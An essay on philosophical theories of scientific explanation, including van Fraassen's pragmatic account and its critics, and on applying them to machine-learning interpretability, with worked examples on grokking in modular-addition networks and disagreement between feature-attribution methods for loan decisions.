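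Context also affects how we evaluate answers. Someone who asks why a flask cracked already knows that it cracked, so the probability that it cracked is 1 and no answer could raise it. We therefore have to judge the answer against only part of what we know. Van Fraassen lets the context determine which part, and admits he is less confident in this half of his theory. Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, points out that Hempel's theory and his own earlier one both had the same difficulty, so the appeal to context has not removed it.

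### The tower and the shadow

The flagpole example seems to show that explanation has a direction that deduction lacks. Van Fraassen thinks this direction comes from the relevance relation, and so from the context. If he is right, the direction should reverse in some contexts, and he tells a story about one such context.

The narrator is having tea on the terrace of an old French nobleman, the Chevalier, when the shadow of a tower moves towards them. The narrator complains, asking why the tower must have such a long shadow, and the Chevalier treats this as a real question. He built the tower in 1930, on the spot where an ancestor had greeted Marie Antoinette, and made it 175 feet high because she would have been 175 years old that year. The height, the position of the sun and the laws of optics determine the length of the shadow.

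Late that night a housemaid gives the narrator a different account. She says the tower marks the place where the Chevalier killed a maid he had loved. He had vowed that at every sunset its shadow would cover the terrace where he first declared his love, so the tower had to be that high.

In the maid's account, the shadow seems to explain the tower. Salmon objects that the Chevalier's earlier desire for a shadow of that length, not the shadow itself, explains the tower's height. Cani (2016), in *The Pragmatics of explanation*, reports Kitcher's objection that the story changes the problem by adding a premise about somebody's intentions. In Kitcher's view, we still have no context in which the original derivation of a pole's height from its shadow explains anything. Cani grants that van Fraassen didn't solve the original problem, but thinks he reinterpreted it and solved the new version.

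The objections seem right. Suppose the Chevalier had miscalculated and the shadow had fallen short of the terrace. The tower would have been just as high, and for the same reason, without the shadow that was supposed to explain its height. Van Fraassen himself introduces the story as a switch from one sort of efficient cause to another, "the second being a person's desires". A defender of causal explanation can accept that description, and everything the maid says, without conceding that shadows explain the heights of towers.

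### Explaining anything by anything

In 1987 Kitcher and Salmon made the more general objection that van Fraassen's formal theory puts no limit on what can be a relevance relation. In logic, a relation can be any set of pairs, even pairs with nothing in common, so we can define a relation under which any answer we like counts as relevant.

For any two truths, even unrelated ones, we can define a relation that makes one the only direct answer to the question of why the other is true. If we ask why a flask cracked, the topic is that the flask cracked, and the contrast class can contain only that and its not having cracked. We can then define R as the relation that "Paris is in France" bears to this topic and contrast class, and that nothing else bears to anything. The topic is true, the alternative is false, Paris is in France, and "Paris is in France" bears R to the topic and contrast class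 by definition. So "because Paris is in France" is a direct answer to the question of why the flask cracked, and it is the only one, since nothing else bears R to the topic and contrast class.

A direct answer of this kind need not score badly under the rules for evaluating answers. Salmon reports that he and Kitcher also proved that any truth can be an indispensable part of an answer that gets the highest marks. They illustrate this with the question of why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963, rather than dying on another day that year or surviving the year, where the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. An astrologer answers with an accurate description of the sky at Kennedy's birth, which astronomical records make practically certain. The astrologer, who knows what happened, manages to derive from astrological theory that Kennedy was bound to die that day, so the answer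 favours the topic as strongly as possible. No other answer could make this one irrelevant, because according to astrology nothing matters more to a person's fate than the sky at their birth.

Kitcher and Salmon think van Fraassen has given the best available theory of the pragmatics of explanation, that is, of how context shapes what people ask for and how they reply. But they deny that such a theory can replace a theory of what makes one fact relevant to another.

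### Can science supply the limit?

Van Fraassen had written that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant", and that context chooses only among the scientifically relevant factors. Lloyd and Anderson (1993), in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation*, follow Alan Richardson in arguing that this answers the objection. They argue that because astrology is not part of accepted science, we should reject the question about Kennedy and the stars, and it makes no sense to ask how well van Fraassen's rules would grade the answers to it. The same reasoning excludes the made-up relation between Paris and the flask. Salmon had noticed such remarks, but he regarded them as informal comments that were never included in the formal theory.

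This seems a fair defence of what van Fraassen meant, but it is less clear that the limit is the right one. In a society whose best theories included astrology, the stars would be scientifically relevant, and an astrological explanation of a king's death could be a good one. Cani accepts this and sees no difficulty in it. Under Hempel and Oppenheim's distinction between correctness and good evidence, the explanation would have been reasonable to believe but never correct, because the stars had no more influence on the deaths of kings then than they have now.

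Lloyd and Anderson have a good reply. When Kitcher and Salmon rule out astral influence, they appeal to "the context of twentieth-century science", because we can only find out what is objectively relevant by using the theories we accept. A realist and a pragmatist with the same scientific beliefs will accept the same questions, give the same explanations and grade them the same way. Lloyd and Anderson think the two differ only in their idea of objectivity. However, needing our theories to judge an explanation doesn't show that an explanation is correct because it agrees with them. We also need our theories to judge the earth's age, but its age doesn't depend on which theories we accept.

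The limit also doesn't exclude explaining a flagpole's height by the length of its shadow, because that explanation uses only accepted optics. To exclude it, we have to say that science treats only the direction from pole to shadow as relevant. Scientists probably do treat it that way, because they think poles cause shadows and not the reverse. So the limit works only if it includes some view about causes, or about whatever else gives explanation its direction.

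Salmon considers adding a rule that R must be a genuine relevance relation, and finds that all the old problems return. Deducibility isn't enough, because if Horace is on the Greenbury School Board and everyone on the board is bald, it follows that Horace is bald, but his membership doesn't explain his baldness. Raising the probability of the topic isn't enough either if the probabilities are only somebody's degrees of belief. A sincere believer in astrology who learned the position of the planets at Kennedy's birth would become much more confident that he would die on the date he did.

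Kitcher and Salmon conclude that van Fraassen must limit what counts as relevant to an explanation, or else anything can explain anything. But such a limit would mean that some theories have an objective merit beyond fitting the observations, which he set out to deny.

Even so, one can accept a limit without accepting explanatory monism. The limit could be a list of permitted relations, and Lloyd and Anderson quote Kitcher and Salmon's own suggestion that the genuine relevance relations may vary with the branch of science and its stage of development. A list that allowed purposes in the study of human action but only physical causes in optics would support pluralism about kinds of explanation. It wouldn't support pluralism about standards, because no list would include astrology, however much the questioner believed in it.

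### Choosing the question and choosing the answer

Someone who says that explanation is relative to the person asking might mean that the person's interests determine the question and the world then determines the answer. They might instead be making the much more radical claim that the same answer to a fully specified question can be correct for one person and incorrect for another. Only the radical claim amounts to pluralism about standards.

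Lewis makes only the moderate claim. In his car crash example, people's interests determine which part of the causal history they want to hear about, but cannot make the licence plate number part of that history.

The philosopher Peter Achinstein gives the speaker a larger role. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1983), as Salmon describes it, explaining is an act like warning or promising, which someone performs by uttering words with a certain intention, in this case to make something understandable. If John is feeling ill, a doctor can explain this by saying "He drank too much last night". If John's wife says the same words to criticise him, they aren't an explanation. So for Achinstein, whether an explanation has taken place depends on the speaker, but whether it is correct doesn't, since to explain something one must believe that one's words give a correct answer, and to understand it one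 must know a correct answer. Salmon complains that Achinstein never says what connection there must be between Nero's being happy and his fiddling for "Nero fiddled because he was happy" to be correct. This is a real gap in the theory, but it doesn't make correctness relative to the speaker.

Van Fraassen is harder to place. Much of what he says is moderate. He compares being an explanation to being a daughter. Every daughter is a woman, but she is a daughter only in relation to her parents. This relativity is harmless, because whose daughter she is doesn't depend on anyone's point of view. He also imagines an omniscient being with no particular interests. It would have all the information needed to answer any why-question, but no such question would ever occur to it, so it would not have explanations in the sense that we do.

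Van Fraassen suggests a sharper conflict when he discusses an example from Norwood Russell Hanson. A doctor explains a death on the road by haemorrhage, a barrister by the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder by a defective brake, and a town planner by tall shrubs at the turning. Van Fraassen says that in a sense we can't combine these answers, because the planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines the road without the shrubs, while the carriage-builder does the opposite. Nobody can hold the brakes fixed and vary them in the same thought. But it may be true both that the driver would have survived with better brakes and that he would have survived without the shrubs, and one person can believe both. The example therefore contains several correct explanations of one death, much like Lewis's crash.

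If van Fraassen's account leads to the radical view, it does so through the relevance relation. Suppose one person says that the shadow's length explains the pole's height because the height follows from it by law, and another says that it doesn't because the shadow didn't produce the pole. Van Fraassen can say that they are asking different questions, since their questions have different relevance relations, and that each can have the correct answer to their own. This makes each person's private standard of explanation part of their question, though it looks moderate because every question still has its answer. The same move would settle any disagreement about explanation, including one between an astrologer and a pathologist over what killed Kennedy. It is more natural to think that the two people in the shadow case are asking the same question and that at least one of them is wrong.

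How radical the theory is therefore depends on the limit. Without one, correctness would vary with the asker. If accepted science sets the limit, as van Fraassen seems to have intended, correctness doesn't vary between people who accept the same science, but it may vary from one century to another. He accepts that Newton's theory explained the tides even though the theory is false, because he thinks one fact explains another relative to a theory. Lewis and Hempel would disagree, because they require an explanans to be true.

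Many people who call explanation relative mean only that its usefulness depends on the listener, which is a separate matter from its correctness. Tae Wan Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, thinks that we should judge explanations of AI systems by how well they serve their audience, but notes that if the aim were to make doctors trust a diagnostic program, hypnotising them might work best. Kim therefore requires an explanation to be reasonably accurate and to enable the listener to say, without relying on lucky guesses, what would have happened if things had been different. Both requirements depend on how the system works as well as on the listener.

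Van Fraassen's theory has also been applied in computer science. In *Explanation from Specification*, Naik and Turán (2020) propose that the users of a machine-learning model should supply the relevance relation. A chemist, for instance, could ask which part of a molecule led the model to classify it as it did. The user decides what sort of thing to look for, but whether a given part of the molecule led to the classification is a matter of fact.

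### What people accept as explanations

In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (2006), the psychologists Tania Lombrozo and Susan Carey studied when people accept explanations by purpose or function. In their first experiments, participants accepted these explanations only when the function had helped to bring about the thing explained. "Rain exists so that plants can grow" doesn't meet this condition, because the needs of plants played no part in producing rain. The maid's explanation meets it only because the Chevalier's purpose led him to build the tower. If these results are typical, ordinary people agree with Salmon about the tower. However, some participants rejected explanations even when the function had played a causal role.

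Lombrozo later studied judgements about causes in *Causal-explanatory pluralism* (2010). An effect usually depends on its cause and is physically connected to it, but sometimes only one of these is true. Suppose a vase is falling and a guest is about to catch it when somebody bumps into the guest, so the vase hits the floor and breaks. The breakage depends on the bump, but no physical process runs from the bump to the vase.

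In two sets of experiments, Lombrozo gave people descriptions of events involving human actions, artefacts or biological traits. The descriptions separated dependence from physical connection, and presented the event in terms of either a goal or function, or a mechanism, as when somebody does the same thing on purpose or by accident. When people thought about the event in terms of goals, they based their judgements on dependence and gave relatively little weight to physical connection, but when they thought about it in terms of mechanisms, they considered both. This makes sense if people with goals can reach them by different routes. Someone determined to break a vase would have found another way if the first had failed, so the particular route matters less.

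In *Experimental Philosophy of Explanation Rising* (2017), Matteo Colombo argues from research of this sort that human psychology contains several concepts of explanation, which would fit well with the variety of theories that philosophers have produced. If he is right, Shaheen's claim that people use explanatory words to express one general concept is hard to defend. But Lombrozo's results are also compatible with a single concept that people apply by looking for different clues in different situations. She proposed that both patterns might come from one interest, in finding relations of dependence that will hold in new circumstances.

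Having several concepts of explanation would not make an explanation's correctness depend on who asks. English speakers use "bank" for two different things, but whether a building is a bank doesn't depend on who is looking at it. Colombo considers the worry that, if there are several concepts, nobody can say what counts as a good explanation. He argues that we can still evaluate explanations by norms such as explanatory power.

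Other experiments show that people's acceptance of an explanation can depend on things that don't affect its correctness, such as how long they have to think about it. Kelemen, Rottman and Seston (2013), in *Professional Physical Scientists Display Tenacious Teleological Tendencies*, asked scientists at leading American universities to judge explanations true or false, either quickly or with no time limit. Some of the explanations made unwarranted appeals to purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. The scientists accepted more of these when they had to hurry, although they remained accurate on the control sentences.

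In an earlier study, *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological phenomena, with or without a sentence of irrelevant neuroscience. They tested 81 adults with no special training, 22 students on a neuroscience course and 48 experts. All three groups found the good explanations more satisfying than the bad ones. Adding the irrelevant neuroscience made explanations, especially bad ones, more satisfying to the untrained adults and the students, but not to the experts.

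Such findings matter to philosophers, who test their definitions against judgements about particular cases. If most people thought that shadows explain flagpoles, or changed their minds depending on the order of the questions, those judgements would be weaker evidence. But we can't determine which judgements are right just by counting them. Weisberg and her colleagues could describe the untrained adults as misled only because they could tell good explanations from bad ones without relying on how satisfying those adults found them.

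## Do theories of scientific explanation apply to machine-learning models?

Philosophers developed their theories of explanation using examples such as thermometers, flagpoles and billiard balls. Whether these theories also apply to a neural network depends partly on what people mean by "explain the model". Suppose that a hospital uses a network to classify mammograms (X-ray images of the breast). A patient may ask why it classified her image as showing dense tissue. An engineer may ask how the trained network gets from images to classifications in general. A researcher may ask why training produced a network that *generalises*, meaning that it also works on images it wasn't trained on.

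These questions can have very different answers. Someone could know every calculation in the trained network and still not know why training produced it. Large networks often have so many adjustable weights that we would expect them to *overfit*, or match the training examples in a way that fails on new ones. Many don't, and Räz wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet explained this satisfactorily. Räz also distinguishes what people want explained from what the explanation has to mention. The patient asks only about one output, but a good answer may have to mention the network's inner workings or its training. It would therefore be a mistake to withhold this information because patients hadn't asked for it.

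### One classifier explained in four ways

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that four philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks just as they apply to any other phenomenon. The first two are Hempel's deductive model and Salmon's account of causal processes. The third is Hempel's inductive-statistical model, in which a law makes what is being explained probable instead of certain. The fourth, new mechanism, explains a phenomenon by the parts that regularly produce it and what those parts do, as when biologists explain how a cell makes proteins.

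Their example is a network that researchers at MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital built to sort breast tissue into four categories, from fatty to dense. Dense tissue is a risk factor for cancer. The researchers trained the network on 41,479 mammograms and tested it on another 8,977. It agreed with experts on 77 per cent of the test images, or 87 per cent when it only had to separate dense from non-dense tissue. Erasmus and colleagues sketch an explanation of each type:

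- A deductive explanation of one classification lists the numbers that make up the image, all the network's weights and connections, and the rule that an image goes into the most probable category. The classification follows logically.
- An inductive-statistical explanation cites the training procedure and the mammograms used in it, which together make it probable that the network's classifications are accurate.
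- A causal explanation follows the signals from the input layer through the network's units, where they combine, to the output.
- A mechanistic explanation describes the units and layers, what each does, and how their arrangement turns an image into a classification. It could go down to the electronics, but Erasmus and colleagues see no need for this unless the classifications turn out to depend on something at that level.

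Erasmus and colleagues argue that an explanation is still an explanation however complex it is, so they reject the common claim that the most accurate networks are too complicated to explain. For example, a conclusion that follows from one law also follows from a thousand laws that jointly entail that law. In their view, people lose understanding as networks grow, and understanding depends on the person as well as on the explanation. They define *interpretation* as replacing one explanation with another that is easier to understand, for instance one that covers only a single patient's image or approximates the network with a simpler function.

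They seem to be right about complexity, but they require very little of an explanation. They accept that if we explain why some salt dissolved, and add that somebody had put a hex on it, we still have a deductive explanation, though a much worse one. Anyone who gave up Hempel's model because of the flagpole will want more than a valid derivation. Räz argues, in discussing neural networks, that fitting the deductive model doesn't show that an explanation is good, because some bad explanations fit it too. Like the complete record behind the fox labelled "dog", the derivation of the patient's result also doesn't show which features of the image made the difference.

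### Páez's objection

In *Axe the X in XAI* (XAI is short for "explainable AI"), the philosopher Andrés Páez replies that the thesis of Erasmus and colleagues is either trivial or false. It is trivial if the explanation of an output is whatever produced it, known or unknown, since every output then has an explanation. It is false if it means that people can always give a true account of what produced the output. Páez goes through the four accounts and concludes that what researchers call explainability in AI bears little resemblance to scientific explanation.

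Páez objects to the deductive explanation on the grounds that Hempel required laws to be general and denied that a finite list of particular facts could be a law. A list of one network's weights looks very much like a list of particular facts. The objection is fair against anyone who wants to use Hempel's model as he meant it. It matters less on Woodward's theory, which requires only a generalisation that would still hold under some interventions.

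Páez also argues that nobody can verify a network's weights, because many different sets of weights would fit the training data equally well. This seems mistaken. The data don't determine the weights, but anyone who has the file they are stored in can read them. If a company keeps a model's weights secret, only the company can check them.

The statistical explanation has a different fault. A network's reliability does not explain how it arrived at a particular classification. Erasmus and colleagues avoid this problem by explaining the network's accuracy instead, but, as Páez observes, Hempel's model was meant to explain individual events.

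Páez objects that in causal and mechanistic explanations of networks, talk of signals passing between units is only an analogy. The units are mathematical, and numbers can't carry a mark the way a baseball carries a scuff. The electrical events in the computer are real causes, but they differ from one run to the next. A network's computation can still give a program explanation of its output, like the sorting program in Jackson and Pettit's account. We can also intervene on the computation: we can set a weight to zero and see whether the output changes. Páez finds it odd that Erasmus and colleagues didn't choose a theory like Woodward's, so his objection counts more against Salmon's theory of marks than against causal explanations of networks.

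Much of the remaining dispute is about words. Both sides agree that a network's internal calculations produce its outputs and that hardly anybody can understand those calculations. Erasmus and colleagues call the full record of the calculations an explanation that needs interpreting. Páez prefers the term "understandable AI" and considers it largely irrelevant whether we call aids to understanding "explanations".

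Erasmus and colleagues disagree with Páez about whether an explanation must be true. Erasmus and colleagues require it to be accurate, and they judge a simplified version by its relation to the accurate one. Páez accepts a simplified model that is strictly false, such as a short list of if-then rules, as long as it is "true enough" for people to use the original model successfully. Páez's standard has the advantage that we can test whether people understand. Páez cites an experiment in which some users of an advice system were told only how different facts would have changed the advice. They did no better than users who received no explanation, either at identifying the factor that had decided the advice or at predicting advice in new cases. Rules improved users' ability to identify the factor but not to predict advice.

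Such tests are useful, but people can pass them with a wrong account. Suppose the network had learned to recognise a label that one clinic prints on its films, and most of that clinic's patients had dense tissue. A rule about how white the tissue looks might predict the network's classifications very well, but it would give the wrong reason for them.

### Different questions and different tests

Yiheng Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, distinguishes four types of explanation by what each is meant to help people change. Applied to the mammogram classifier, they look like this:

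| Type | A typical question | The explanation succeeds if |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | What in the network led to this classification? | it identifies something that would change the output if we changed it |
| Explication | What does this result mean for me? | the patient understands it |
| Expectation | How does the network behave in general? | the network keeps behaving that way on other images |
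| Role | Should a hospital use this network for this purpose? | it shows how the network fits the rules and expectations around its use |

*Feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for its share in a prediction, belongs to the diagnostic type. To show why nobody should substitute one type for another, Yao imagines a patient who has received the wrong prescription. Telling the patient that the prescriber was a qualified doctor doesn't explain what went wrong, though it is the right answer if the patient wants to know whether the prescriber was allowed to write prescriptions.

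This classification is useful but less pluralist than it sounds. The four types answer different questions, so they can't conflict over the same answer to the same question. Yao also derives all four from Woodward's view of causes as things we could manipulate to change an outcome. The types also depend on one another, because an explication that is clear to the patient is still misleading unless it matches what happened in the network. Role-explanations fit the classification least well, because asking whether a hospital should use a network is asking for a justification. A hospital that bought a bad network because it was cheap could fully explain its choice without justifying it.

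Räz argues that the ways of making a model interpretable do not correspond neatly to the kinds of explanation that philosophers distinguish. Machine learning and science both contain a lot of variety, but they are different fields, so we can't infer variety in one from variety in the other.

A *linear model* of house prices might start from a fixed sum and add 2,000 euros for every square metre and 10,000 for every bathroom. A *decision tree* might split houses by whether they are larger than 100 square metres, then by whether they have a garden, and give one price for each combination. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, finds that people grasp these two types of model in different ways. In a linear model, an extra square metre adds the same amount to the price of any house, so whoever understands one part of the model understands all of it. A decision tree lacks this uniformity, but it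 divides houses into a few groups and gives every house in a group the same price. These are two sorts of interpretability, but they don't require two kinds of explanation, because in both cases we explain a predicted price by showing how it depends on the facts about the house.

Some explanations of neural networks don't correspond to any sort of interpretability, because they don't make any particular network easier to understand. For example, mathematicians have proved that certain neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as we like. This explains mathematically how networks can do so many different things. As Räz notes, it doesn't explain how any actual network came to do them, because the proofs don't describe how people train networks.

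### An answer for everyone

Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, take the more radical view that whether something is an explanation depends on who hears it. There could be many reasons why a car is red: it reflects light with a wavelength of about 625 to 740 nanometres, somebody painted it red, red is its owner's favourite colour, or the dealer had no cars in other colours. They argue that a reason becomes an explanation only if it is relevant to the hearer's purpose, enables the hearer to act in a more informed way, and is at least roughly true. They infer that nobody can determine whether something is an explanation for someone else, and that no automated system can give an answer guaranteed to explain its decision to everyone.

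There is surely no such guarantee if explaining something to people means getting them to understand it. A child who has never heard of wavelengths will not understand the answer about light. Erasmus and colleagues would say that the child had received an explanation but not understood it, so any disagreement between them and Besold and Uckelman seems to be only about the word "explanation".

Teachers find out whether pupils have understood an explanation by setting them new problems, and the experiment with the advice system worked in much the same way, so the claim that nobody can judge an explanation for someone else is too strong. Besold and Uckelman also require that a good explanation not be too far from the truth, whoever hears it. The story that Zeus causes thunder by throwing thunderbolts fails this requirement, so they consider it a poor explanation even though it could satisfy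 people and give them something to do about thunder, such as making a sacrifice.

### Grokking

Researchers have explained *grokking* in detail, so it is a good case for testing whether different explanations of a network can coexist. A network groks when it fits its training data almost perfectly, performs badly on new data for a long time, and then fairly suddenly starts to do well on the new data.

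Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in small networks trained to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers. A network trained on 30 per cent of them soon got all of those right but failed on most of the others. After around 10,000 *epochs*, or passes through the training data, it got nearly all the others right too.

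By examining the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, and adds two numbers a and b by combining their angles. It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113),

where k takes the values 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These values are called frequencies. When c is the right answer, every cosine is 1. One frequency would not be enough, because an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets a cosine of 0.998 when k is 14. But when k is 35, the same answer gets −0.99. If the five terms had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and this wrong one only about 1.4.

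Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the network's computation. The network performed much worse when they removed any of the five frequencies, but removing everything else cut its average error on a standard measure by 70 per cent.

They then used these frequencies to follow the network through training. It memorised the training pairs in the first 1,400 epochs. From then until about epoch 9,400, it relied more and more on the circular method, though its performance on new pairs hardly changed. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), by Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, what the network had memorised was still interfering with the general method. Over the next 4,600 epochs, the network shed what it had memorised, and its performance on new pairs jumped. The sudden improvement therefore came at the end of a gradual process, but Nanda and colleagues could not predict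 when it would come.

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, ask why a network would keep changing once it gets its training examples right. They suppose that the network contains one circuit that memorises and another that generalises, where a *circuit* is a part of a network thought to produce a particular behaviour. Training rewards a network for giving right answers high scores, which usually takes large weights. It often also includes *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces high scores with small weights.

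A memorising circuit needs more weight for every additional example, while a generalising circuit needs no more for 5,000 examples than for 3,000. The generalising circuit is therefore more efficient above some critical number of examples. The network learns the generalising circuit more slowly, so it memorises first, but training can then reduce the total penalty by shifting weight from the memorising circuit to the generalising one.

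Varma and colleagues derived new predictions from this explanation, and it passed the kind of test that few explanations of neural networks have passed. If a network has grokked and is then trained further on fewer examples than the critical number, memorising again needs smaller weights than generalising, so accuracy on new pairs should fall. It fell from 100 per cent to almost zero, and the number of examples at which this happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay, as they had also predicted. Near the critical number, the two circuits should need weights of similar size. In at least 6 of 200 training runs near that number, the network ended up with middling accuracy on new pairs.

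The two accounts mostly explain different things. Nanda and colleagues explain how the trained network adds, and Varma and colleagues explain why training favours a circuit that generalises. But both also help to explain why this network's accuracy jumped when it did, after barely changing for thousands of epochs. Here, Nanda and colleagues' account is much like a process explanation, since the growth of the circular method and the loss of the memorised answers produced the improvement. Varma and colleagues' account is much like a program explanation, since the greater efficiency of generalising ensured that some such change would happen but did not determine which frequencies the network would use.

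Each explanation adds something to the other. We couldn't tell from the efficiency account that the network adds by combining angles, or from the account of the angles that a smaller training set would reverse the improvement. They also support each other, since Varma and colleagues cite the findings of Nanda and colleagues as evidence that a generalising circuit exists and develops slowly. We can judge both by Woodward's test, because removing a frequency and shrinking the training set each change how well the network does, so this case has two correct explanations but needs only one standard.

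### What later work has made of the two accounts

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports the circular method in a very different sort of network, an image generator that had learned to add numbers shown as pictures. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention, a component that combines information from different parts of the input, can use an algorithm for modular addition that doesn't rely on the trigonometric identities. So the account by Nanda and colleagues is correct for the networks they examined and others that work the same way, but it doesn't explain how all networks add.

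The efficiency account has a more serious limitation, which Varma and colleagues admitted from the start. It depends on weight decay, and some networks grok without it. They suggested that something else in training may also favour efficient circuits, and concluded that their explanation was incomplete but not wrong. They also did not explain why generalising circuits develop more slowly. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) also says that earlier work on regularities and mechanisms had not explained why grokking takes so long, and proposes a law for the delay.

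Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove that the same delay can occur in a much simpler model, linear regression with weight decay, and that training settings can lengthen or eliminate it. A linear model has nothing much like an algorithm for adding on a circle, so grokking doesn't require competition between two elaborate circuits. This doesn't refute Varma and colleagues, who claimed only that their ingredients were sufficient.

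*On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) describes two rival accounts. In one, training is at first inefficient and captures only the simplest patterns. In the other, the cause is a mismatch between the patterns in the training data and those in the test data. According to *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), nobody has yet proposed a unified explanation.

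Grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has fit its training data, may not have a single explanation. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026), which analyses how grokking can happen without weight decay, warns that similar learning curves can hide different reasons for the delay. In the same way, two patients can have the same pattern of fever from different infections, and their doctors can correctly give different diagnoses. If grokking is like that, several of the rival accounts may be correct, each for different networks. But researchers who disagree about why one particular network grokked can still test their accounts by changing its training set or weight decay and retraining it.

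## Why do methods give different explanations of the same prediction?

The standard methods often give different explanations of the same prediction, even when the model is so simple that everybody knows exactly how it works. This happens even though anyone with access to a trained model can run it as often as they like, which should make it easier to agree about why it made a particular prediction than about why a network grokked.

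### One loan, three answers

Suppose a bank's model approves a loan if the applicant has a good salary or a guarantor. Maria has both, so the model approves her loan. We can write 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and ask how much each condition contributed to the 1.

One popular kind of feature attribution uses *Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort. We start from a reference applicant who has neither a good salary nor a guarantor, and give this applicant Maria's attributes one at a time. If we add the salary first, the output goes from 0 to 1, and adding the guarantor then changes nothing. If we add the guarantor first, the guarantor gets the 1 and the salary gets nothing. The Shapley value of each condition is its average contribution over the two orders:

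- salary: (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5
- guarantor: (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5

With more inputs, we have to average over every possible order. Ten inputs have more than 3.6 million orders, so programs usually estimate the average from a sample of them.

Another method starts with Maria's actual inputs and removes one at a time. Without her salary she still has a guarantor, so the output stays at 1 and the salary gets 1 − 1 = 0. The guarantor gets 0 for the same reason.

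A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change, usually the smallest, that would have led to a different prediction. Maria would have to lose both her salary and her guarantor for the model to refuse her.

The methods give different explanations because they measure different things, and each calculation is correct. The Shapley value measures how much a condition raises the output above the reference, averaged over the orders in which we could add the conditions. Removing one input shows whether Maria would still have got the loan if only that input were missing. The counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change that would have made the bank refuse her. The zeros arise for the same reason as in the case of uranium atoms B and D, where either would have been enough.

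A second bank's model approves a loan only if the applicant has both a good salary and a guarantor. It approves Maria too.

| | First bank (either is enough) | Second bank (both are needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Removing one input at a time | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Smallest change that reverses the approval | losing both | losing either one |

The Shapley values are the same at both banks, so someone who knew only these values couldn't tell Maria whether she would still qualify if her guarantor withdrew.

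Attributions also depend on the reference. If we compare Maria with an applicant who has a good salary but no guarantor, the first bank approves both, so there is no difference to divide and each condition gets 0. If we compare her with a population in which half the people have a good salary and half of each group have a guarantor, the bank approves three quarters of them. That leaves a difference of 0.25, and each condition gets 0.125. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, count the reference and the meaning of an absent input among five choices that determine what an attribution means. They think that when two methods differ, asking which one is correct is usually a badly posed question.

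We should be careful with this reply, because someone could use van Fraassen's theory to settle any dispute in the same way, even one between an astrologer and a pathologist. But those two disagree about what the stars do, whereas people who prefer Shapley values and people who prefer removing inputs can agree both that Maria would have got her loan from the first bank without a guarantor and that the average over orders is 0.5. Each method can also give a wrong answer to its own question. For example, a program that reported Shapley values of 0.9 and 0.1 for Maria would have miscalculated.

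### The disagreement problem

In practice people rarely know the rule a model follows, which is why they use these methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to directly compare the numbers the methods produced, because different methods use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

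Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top features on two lists, checking whether the lists contain the same features and whether those features have the same ranks, the same signs, or both. The other two compare how the lists order a chosen set of features, using the correlation between the rankings and the share of pairs in the same order. Suppose one method ranks salary first, debts second and age third, while another ranks salary first, age second and debts third. The lists contain the same three features, but only salary has the same rank, and two of the three pairs are in the same order.

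They then compared six methods on tables, text and images. Two were LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple linear model to the results, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values. The other four used *gradients*, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly.

- One table described 4,937 criminal defendants by seven features. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in somewhat opposite orders for several defendants.
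- On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words.
- On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Two of the gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

The methods appeared to agree more about the defendants when Krishna and colleagues measured only what fraction of their top five features two methods shared. But any two lists of five features out of seven must share at least three, so this measure couldn't have fallen below 0.6.

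They suggest that more complex models may lead methods to produce "differently false explanations". That may be part of the reason, but Maria's loan shows that methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. The six measures can't distinguish these two cases because they compare explanations with one another, not with the model.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published, and another third were that one explanation fitted their intuitions better. Of the fourteen participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation matched the model. These are small numbers, but it is worrying that people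 choose explanations because they look right, since someone who already expects a model to rely on sensible features will then conclude that it does.

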